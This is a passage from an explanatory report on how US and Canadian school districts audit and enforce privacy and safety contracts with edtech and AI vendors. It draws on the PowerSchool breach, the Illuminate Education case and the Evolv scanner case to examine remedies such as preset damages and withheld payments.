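Like the 2022 benchmark, the newer studies found that a document is a poor guide to what an app does. Districts can look up some products in App Microscope, Internet Safety Labs' public database, but an old entry may describe a version that no longer exists.

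Traffic testing of an AI product can show a student's question going from the laptop to the vendor's server, but not whether the vendor then forwards it to a model developer with the student's name attached. The former AllHere engineer said such forwarding happened in Los Angeles. A district needs the vendor's own records to check for it.

### Audit rights and why districts seldom use them

Version 1 of the NDPA gives districts a right to see those records. In California's version 1.5, a district may audit the vendor's security and privacy measures once a year, and again after unauthorized access. It must give ten business days' notice and sign a confidentiality agreement. The vendor then has to provide reasonable access to its facilities, staff and records, and refusing to cooperate is a material breach. Districts still sign this older form. For example, Cambridge Public Schools and iChineseU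 have a version 1.0 agreement filed in January 2026.

Districts that sign version 2.2 get only a copy of the vendor's own yearly audit. Under the AFT standard, Microsoft must give the academy its certification reports on request and keep records of any conversations it uses for safety purposes available for audit. Fortune (2026) reported these terms as "audit rights", but the standard doesn't let a district send in its own auditor.

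Nobody appears to have published how often districts use their audit rights, but they probably do so rarely. A product for 2,000 students at $5 each costs $10,000 a year, so a $10,000 audit would double that year's price. Few districts employ anyone who could read the vendor's server records, and districts may not be free to share the results. Keith and colleagues conclude that even traffic testing, which is simpler than an audit, is more than schools should have to do. Their own study didn't need an audit clause, because the testers worked from outside with ordinary or dummy accounts.

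States are better placed to do this work. Even under version 2.2, a district can require a vendor to cooperate when a state or federal agency audits the district's use of a product. One state audit of a popular AI tutor could serve hundreds of districts. Utah also gives its schools a reason to act on the results. Since July 2026, state law has required them to notify vendors of unauthorized data use and end the contract if the vendor doesn't remedy a confirmed violation, according to Malwarebytes' *Popular school apps may be sharing student data with advertisers* (2026).

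### A reading program that gains a chatbot

Suppose a district approves a reading program in August 2023 and signs a three-year version 1 agreement. The vendor lists students' names, reading scores and records of how they use the program. The clauses below follow California's 2025 text, so a 2023 agreement might differ in places.

| Date | What happens | What the district notices | What it can do under the agreement |
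|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The vendor hires a model developer as a subprocessor | Nothing | Nothing yet; the vendor must hold the developer to equally strict data terms |
| February | A chatbot appears in students' accounts | A teacher sees it on a student's screen and reports it | Ask what data it collects; the agreement covers future services, so the vendor owed no notice |
| March | The privacy officer finds that the vendor never listed conversations | A mismatch between the product and the agreement | Audit the vendor, demand deletion within 60 days, or end the contract for a breach |
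| May | The vendor replaces the model | Nothing, unless someone repeats saved conversations | Nothing |
| August | The agreement expires | The date on the calendar | Refuse to renew without new terms |

The district's best chance to act comes in March, but its claim is open to dispute. Keith and colleagues note that older agreements defined student data as only what the district provided, so the vendor could argue that conversations typed by students never belonged on the list. The district would have a good answer if its agreement also covers what students create. In practice, it would probably ask the vendor to switch off the chatbot and delete the conversations, and most vendors would rather do that than argue over definitions.

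If nobody had reported the chatbot in February, the district might not have found it until the agreement expired six months later. With a review every June, the district would have found it after four months.

Version 2.2 would have helped with the data. The vendor would have had to send an addendum naming the chatbot and the new types of data, and the district could have objected within 30 days. If the vendor had added the chatbot without telling anyone, the district could have ended both the privacy agreement and the purchase contract. But neither version would have helped with the new model in May, or with a chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice. The district can fill those gaps when it renews in August, with a clause such as this:

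> The vendor will give the district 60 days' written notice before it adds an AI feature, replaces the underlying model or gives student data to a new subprocessor. New AI features will stay off for students until the district approves them in writing. A replacement model must pass the district's safety test before students use it. If the district refuses a change, the vendor will supply the program without it, or the district may end the contract and recover its fees for the unused term.

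If a model developer gives a small vendor less than 60 days' notice of a model change, the district could accept shorter notice from the vendor, as long as the chatbot stays off until the new model passes. While it is off, students would still have the reading program they had in 2023.

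## When a vendor breaks its promises

If the vendor of that reading program signs the new clause and then switches on another chatbot without telling the district, the district can respond in seven ways, from sending a letter to filing a complaint that may start a government investigation. Few districts seem to do much more than send the letter. In three well-documented cases, involving student records, grading software and weapons scanners, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers did most of the enforcing, and the vendors have so far paid little or nothing per affected student.

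### What a district has to prove

| Remedy, mildest first | What the district has to prove | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of breach | Nothing yet, but the letter should name the term, the date and the evidence | Somebody has to notice the failure |
| Cure | That the failure remains when the cure period ends | The vendor may have a "reasonable" time, as in the AFT standard, instead of a number of days |
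| Withheld payment | That the contract allows it, or that the breach is serious enough to excuse payment | The district has often paid for the year in advance |
| Termination | A material breach that the vendor hasn't repaired, or any breach under the NDPA | The district needs a replacement |
| Damages | A breach, a loss it caused, and the size of the loss | The contract caps what the vendor owes |
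| Indemnity | That somebody else's claim against the district falls within the clause | The clause may not cover the claim |
| Referral to a regulator | Nothing; the regulator has to prove that the vendor broke a law | The regulator picks its cases, and any money usually goes to the state |

Withholding payment is risky for a school district. Under the usual rules of American contract law, which a contract or a state statute can change, the district will have broken the contract by not paying if a court later decides that the vendor's breach was minor. A safer contract makes part of the fee due only after the vendor has delivered something specific.

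To win damages, a district must show with reasonable certainty how much it lost because of the breach, and that both sides could have foreseen such a loss when they signed. If a vendor deletes records a month late and nobody steals them in that month, the vendor has clearly breached the contract, but the district has no loss to recover.

Indemnity is the vendor's promise to pay for other people's claims against the district, so it matters most when a family sues. Many software contracts limit it to claims that the vendor copied someone else's work. A district that wants indemnity for lawsuits over what a chatbot told a child has to ask for it.

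### PowerSchool's promises and the 2024 breach

PowerSchool learned of its breach from a ransom note on 28 December 2024. Since 19 December, a hacker had been using a subcontractor's login to enter PowerSource, the company's support portal, and copy student and teacher records from its customers' systems. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that the breach affected nearly 50 million people and 4,700 districts. PowerSchool paid the ransom, but in May 2025 the Toronto and Peel school boards received new demands over the same data. A federal judge later sentenced a 19-year-old student to four years in prison for the hack.

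Alberta OIPC's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), by the province's privacy commissioner, compares what PowerSchool had promised 33 school bodies with what it did:

| What PowerSchool agreed to | What the commissioner found |
|---|---|
| Secure logins at or above the applicable standards | A password alone was enough to enter the support portal |
| Restrict access to people who needed it | Remote access to schools' records stayed on when nobody had asked for support |
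| Have outside auditors assess its security | The SOC 2 audit and a trial break-in by hired testers both left out the support portal |
| Tell customers within 72 hours when an outsider gets in | It told them after ten days |
| Delete a customer's data after the contract ends | One former customer's records were still online more than three years later |

PowerSchool denies that it broke its contracts. It says it needed the ten days to confirm whose data the hacker had taken, and that remote access stayed on only where a customer had left it on. The commissioner rejected both arguments. The 72-hour term applied "where access is by a third party", whether or not PowerSchool had confirmed whose data was taken. Two of the school bodies learned of the remote access setting only because of the breach.

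The former customer was an Alberta school division that ended its contract in 2021. In July 2022, one of its technicians noticed that the division's system was still online and asked PowerSchool to purge the data and take the system down. PowerSchool replied that the decommissioning was "complete". In January 2025, the division learned that the breach included its records, and staff found that they could still log in. The commissioner faulted both sides for never properly settling the deletion, because neither the division's original letter nor PowerSchool's 2022 reply mentioned the data. A school division in Saskatchewan had a similar experience. A district that leaves a vendor can check whether its system is still online by trying its old login a month later.

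### What the Canadian commissioners said about the schools

Twenty Ontario school boards and the province's education ministry also used PowerSchool, and the breach affected about 3.86 million people there. For Ontario IPC's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), an investigator at the provincial privacy commissioner's office asked each how it made sure PowerSchool kept its promises. Most had no formal system. Many looked at their contracts only when something went wrong with the service, and some of those contracts dated from as far back as 2011.

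Most of the boards had relied on PowerSchool's website, which said the company held security certificates. When the boards asked for the 2024 audit reports at the investigator's request, PowerSchool called the reports confidential and didn't release them until her office intervened, although most contracts promised access to them. Some boards also had a contractual right to a copy of PowerSchool's incident response plan, which PowerSchool initially refused to provide.

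Reading the reports probably wouldn't have prevented the breach. An expert might have noticed that the SOC 2 report omitted the support portal and asked why. But a separate ISO 27001 audit in June 2024 appears to have covered the portal, and it found nothing wrong. Somebody used the stolen login about two months later. PowerSchool's logs didn't go back far enough to show whether that person took anything.

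The boards had also made the breach worse by keeping too much data. Peel's records went back to 1965. Some boards had stored students' health card and social insurance numbers, and most of those the investigator asked admitted that they had no authority to collect them. Enforcing its own retention schedule may be the cheapest protection a district has, because deleted records can't be stolen.

Both commissioners held the schools legally responsible for their vendor's security. Alberta's commissioner found that all 33 school bodies had failed in their duty to protect personal information, partly because of PowerSchool's failings. One school body objected that it had followed the province's contract-writing guide. The commissioner accepted that the terms looked adequate and that relying on them was reasonable, but ruled that a public body must also check that the vendor has the promised measures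 in place. This is hard for a small board with no security staff. Calgary's public board maintained that it had done enough, according to LiveWire Calgary's *CBE has done enough to combat data breach* (2025).

The boards had some warning. In an earlier case about attendance software, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC) approved the York Region board's contract but criticized the board for failing to oversee the vendor (*IPC concludes investigation into school board's use of cloud-based data service*). York Region was also one of the 20 boards in the PowerSchool case.

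Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigated PowerSchool itself, but dropped the investigation after the company committed to better security. CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures* (2025) reports that the commitments included an independent security assessment by March 2026. The commitments may well improve PowerSchool's security, but they don't compensate a school for telling thousands of parents about the breach ten days late.

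### The lawsuits against PowerSchool

American districts took PowerSchool to court over its data breach. In March 2025, the law firm Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost (F3 Law), where Mark Williams wrote the NDPA, invited any district that had held a data privacy contract with PowerSchool since December 2020 to join a group action (*PowerSchool Data Breach Mass Action Lawsuit*, 2025). By June, more than 100 districts were taking legal action, according to Today's General Counsel's *Memphis School District Sues PowerSchool Over Data Breach* (2025). The Memphis district accused the company of negligence, breach of contract and false advertising.

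A federal judicial panel had sent the suits by students, parents and staff to one court in Southern California, partly because their claims were virtually identical, according to JPML's *MDL 3149 Transfer Order* (2025). The districts' suits are before the same judge. Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he issued four orders partly rejecting attempts by PowerSchool and its owner, Bain Capital, to have the claims thrown out. The districts' contract claims survived. According to KTMC's *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*, a page by one of the firms representing the districts, the judge dismissed their claims against Bain because the court lacked jurisdiction. The districts have since filed a new complaint against Bain and Movate, the contractor involved in the breach.

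By August 2026, twenty months after the breach, the two sides were exchanging evidence, and no court had decided whether PowerSchool broke its contracts or what it owed. In a separate case, the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition*, filed in September 2025, accuses PowerSchool of misrepresenting its security to schools and puts the number of affected Texans at more than 800,000.

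A proposed settlement over another PowerSchool product gives some idea of what a student's privacy claim is worth. Students sued over data collection in Naviance, which schools use for college and career planning. GovTech reports that the settlement would pay $17.25 million to a class of more than 10 million people, or at most $1.73 each before lawyers' fees. PowerSchool denies liability in that case too.

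Nobody seems to have counted the districts that left PowerSchool over the breach. North Carolina's schools moved to a competitor in 2025, but the state had chosen the replacement before the breach. The Ontario investigator advised boards to renegotiate with PowerSchool and raised termination only as a threat, so she evidently expected most of them to stay.

### Illuminate Education

The FTC alleges that Illuminate told school systems in its contracts that it would encrypt student data and that its practices met or exceeded the best in the industry. The agency says the company stored data in plain text until at least January 2022. An outside vendor had warned Illuminate of numerous vulnerabilities two years earlier.

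In late December 2021, a hacker broke into Illuminate Education's systems using the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The hacker reached data on 10.1 million students, including some health information. Marashlian, in *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*, describes 13 days of unrestricted access. Illuminate noticed the intrusion in January 2022 but took nearly two years to tell some districts, which together had more than 380,000 students.

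New York City told its schools to stop using Illuminate's products by the end of that school year. Many other districts kept them, and the education software company Renaissance bought Illuminate later in 2022.

In November 2025, almost four years after the breach, the attorneys general of California, New York and Connecticut announced a $5.1 million settlement. California received $3.25 million, New York $1.7 million and Connecticut $150,000. New York's share came to about a dollar for each affected student in the state, and the total came to about 50 cents for each of the 10.1 million students affected. The money went to the states, not to families or districts.

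The FTC proposed its own order on 1 December, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025) reported. The final version of June 2026, according to the FTC, requires Illuminate to run a security program, delete data it doesn't need and follow a public retention schedule. It also limits what data the company may collect. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) credits public comments, including EPIC's own, with strengthening these limits.

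The order doesn't require Illuminate to pay anything, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Each later violation could bring a penalty of up to $51,744. That gives Illuminate more reason to encrypt its data than any school contract did, but the order came only after the company had lost the data.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to detect weapons without making students empty their bags. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of claiming without support that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, and that they were more accurate than metal detectors. This case is closer to one involving a chatbot, because the broken promise was about how well an AI product performs.

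In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner into a school and stabbed another student with it. According to the FTC, the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. The self-harm test drafted earlier limits false alarms so that a vendor can't improve detection by letting them rise this way.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order bars it from making unsupported claims about its scanners. Schools were generally locked into contracts for several years, but the order let those that had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 cancel without proving a breach. It included no fine or refund, so a school that had already paid for its scanners gained little from canceling.

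| | PowerSchool | Illuminate | Evolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the failure | The hacker, by sending a ransom note | The company, after an outside vendor's warning | A school, after a stabbing; journalists also questioned the claims |
| Who acted | Districts, families, Texas, Canadian commissioners | Three states and the FTC | The FTC |
| Time taken | 15 months to a ruling that contract claims may proceed | Almost 4 years to the state settlement, 4½ to the final FTC order | 2 years from the stabbing |
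| Payment per affected student | None ordered by a court as of August 2026 | About 50 cents | None |
| Did districts keep buying? | Mostly, it appears | New York City stopped; many others stayed | Yes; Evolv's revenue grew in 2025 |

No district discovered any of these failures by checking the contract. Even the best contractual protections would have done little to prevent the damage unless someone had used them to inspect the product.

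### Why districts rarely enforce

The simplest explanation is that a lawsuit can cost more than it recovers. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about one year's fees, which would be $50,000 for the district of 10,000 students in the earlier example. Suppose a breach costs that district $120,000 for letters, a telephone line for parents, legal advice and an investigator, and a lawsuit would cost another $200,000. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even if the district wins the full $50,000, it ends up $150,000 poorer than if it had not sued.

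Some contracts set a higher liability cap for data breaches, or no cap, and a district should ask for one of these terms before it signs. A court may also refuse to apply a cap to fraud or gross negligence, but the district would have to pay for a lawsuit to get that ruling.

The cap doesn't matter for many losses because nobody can put a price on them. PowerSchool's notice came seven days after the 72-hour limit. A parent who could have frozen a child's credit record a week earlier lost a week of protection, but probably can't prove that a thief took advantage of the delay. The school lost some of the parents' trust, but has no expense to claim for it.

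Lock-in also makes it hard for a district to drop a vendor. A records system holds attendance, timetables and report cards, and most of the people who would have to replace it are busy dealing with the breach. The district may also have just renewed its contract for three years.

Districts also have good reason to fear the publicity. When a superintendent announces that a vendor broke its promises, parents are likely to ask who was supposed to be checking. A lawsuit lets the vendor demand the district's files, which may show that the district kept records for decades or never read an audit report. The Alberta and Ontario reports contain many such admissions. Families may also sue the district along with the vendor, as they did in Chicago over Naviance. According to GovTech, they accused the district of failing to make sure that data protections were followed.

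For most districts acting alone, a stern letter and a tougher renewal are probably the sensible response to a breach. But vendors can work this out too, and a promise that no customer can afford to enforce won't much affect how they spend their security budgets.

### What the contracts gave the regulators

A promise in a school contract may be worth having even if the district never sues over it, because the FTC may be able to act when a vendor breaks it. The FTC relied mainly on its power to stop deceptive practices in its cases against both Illuminate and Evolv. To use that power, it has to identify a claim that would mislead customers about something that matters to them, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or put a price on a child's lost privacy. Illuminate's contractual promise to encrypt student data was specific enough to be true or false, while a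 lawyer could dismiss its website's claim that it protected "your data like it's our own" as advertising talk.

The same complaint cites Illuminate's failure to notify districts in time, "as promised". Texas likewise builds its case on what PowerSchool told schools. In both cases, a government that could afford to sue used a vendor's promises to districts as evidence.

The contracts also required more than the law did. When PowerSchool was late with its notice, Alberta's privacy law did not yet require schools to report breaches, so the commissioner concluded that the delay violated the agreements but not the law. The delay was a violation only because the contracts included a 72-hour term, and only the schools could pursue it.

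This helps, but only if a regulator takes an interest, and regulators tend to act on breaches affecting millions. A reading app that breaks its deletion promise in three small districts is unlikely to attract the FTC's attention. The help also comes late. A student who was in ninth grade when the hacker entered Illuminate's systems had left high school before the states settled.

### When the broken promise is about what an AI says

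Unless the contract says otherwise, a district generally has no right to be told when a vendor's chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, and the child may be the only witness. A data breach, by contrast, leaves evidence such as access logs, a list of stolen fields and often a ransom note, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain breaches.

Districts rightly press vendors to delete students' conversations quickly, so the transcript may be gone by the time a family complains. A contract can require the vendor to securely preserve any conversation that triggers a safety alert or a complaint until the district has investigated. This reduces students' privacy, so the district should limit the requirement to those conversations and let only a few named people read them.

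Contract damages are a poor remedy when a chatbot gives a student a terrible answer, even if the transcript survives. The vendor can say that the chatbot usually answers well, and that the contract promised reasonable care and not perfection. It can also say that a distressed thirteen-year-old had many other influences, so nobody can show that this reply caused the harm. The vendor may be right, but even if it is wrong, the child suffered the injury, and the district's own loss may amount to a few hours of a counselor's time.

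A district can avoid most of these arguments by defining a breach as a failed test rather than an injured student. Under the self-harm clause, the evaluator's transcripts would be enough to prove that the chatbot handled only 95 of 100 disclosures properly when the contract required 98. The district would not have to prove what caused a child's despair or wait for a child to be hurt.

A written failure rate would also help a regulator. Evolv got into trouble because it made specific claims about detection that outsiders could check against its results. A vendor that calls its tutor "designed with student safety in mind" gives the FTC almost nothing to disprove. If the vendor instead states in a contract that its tutor misses no more than two disclosures in a hundred, and its internal tests show fifteen, it has a serious problem. A careful vendor will resist giving a number for this reason,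 and a district can learn something from how strongly it resists.

The litigation against social media companies shows that plaintiffs can make progress in court over harms that are difficult to price. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* let part of the school districts' joint complaint about addictive design go forward. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 52 states and territories, according to Arundel's *3 things districts need to know* (2026). It also agreed to add daily time limits to its products and block notifications during the school day.

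Those changes concern how a product treats children, and a district would want similar changes from an AI vendor. But the states sued Meta under consumer protection and children's privacy laws, and even with the resources of dozens of attorneys general, they needed almost three years. The case is encouraging for governments, but it provides little evidence about whether a single district could enforce its contract.

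### Preset damages, held payments and shared lawsuits

The Ontario investigator recommends that school boards write "penalties or other clear consequences" into their contracts. An American district should be careful with the word "penalties", because U.S. courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish. They will enforce preset damages, usually called liquidated damages, if the amount was a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to calculate. Liquidated damages suit late breach notices and unsafe chatbots well because the losses they cause are hard to calculate.

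Suppose a contract set damages at 10 cents per affected person for each day that a breach notice is late. PowerSchool's notice was seven days late, so it would have owed $7,000 to a district with 10,000 affected people, and the district would not have had to prove what any family lost. If every affected customer had the same term, PowerSchool would have owed about $35 million for nearly 50 million people. That would have given it a strong reason to send a short warning on day three and fill in the details later.

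Preset damages have to be defensible, so the district should record how it arrived at the amounts. It should also make sure that the liability cap doesn't limit them. For a chatbot, the clause could let the district deduct a share of the monthly fee for each month the vendor leaves a failed feature on. A vendor might decide to pay and leave the feature on, so the contract should still require it to switch the feature off.

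Holding back payment works better for behavior, because the district keeps the money until the vendor earns it. Our district could pay 70 percent of its $50,000 fee during the year and the last $15,000 only when the independent evaluator reports a pass. If 134 districts each held back $15,000, the vendor would have about $2 million at stake in a single year, which is what the self-harm alert in the earlier example cost to build. None of the districts would have to leave the vendor or retrain teachers.

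Holding back part of the payment until the product passes a test also protects a district if the vendor goes bankrupt. Los Angeles had already paid AllHere about $3 million when the company collapsed, and a claim for damages against a bankrupt startup is worth very little. But small vendors need cash to pay their staff, so a consortium could hold back a smaller share from them, or run the test early in the year so that vendors with good products are paid by October. The contract also has to name the evaluator and the pass mark. Otherwise the vendor will say that the district is inventing a failure to save money.

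If a district's contract has neither clause, its remaining option is to take legal action with other districts. A lawyer who works for a third of the winnings would earn less than $17,000 from our district's capped claim, too little to justify taking the case. With 100 such districts, the fee would be about $1.67 million. Each district would keep about $33,000 if they won, and would usually owe the lawyer nothing if they lost. It would still have to hand over documents and wait, as the PowerSchool plaintiffs are doing.

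Ontario's commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, wants boards to act together much earlier. In a message attached to the report, she calls on them to negotiate jointly, share their experts' analyses of audit reports, and demand repairs together, so that a vendor that refuses risks losing every school board contract in the province. Nobody has tried this on PowerSchool yet. It would put far more pressure on a vendor than 20 separate letters, provided the boards had another place to keep their records.

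Shared contract wording makes enforcement easier. If 300 districts have signed the same clause and the vendor breaks it in the same way, one set of evidence can prove the breach for all of them. KTMC describes the districts' case as a uniform breach of PowerSchool's contracts. The Ontario boards would have a harder time with a claim over late notice, because some of their contracts required notice within 24 hours, some within 48 or 72, and others set no deadline.
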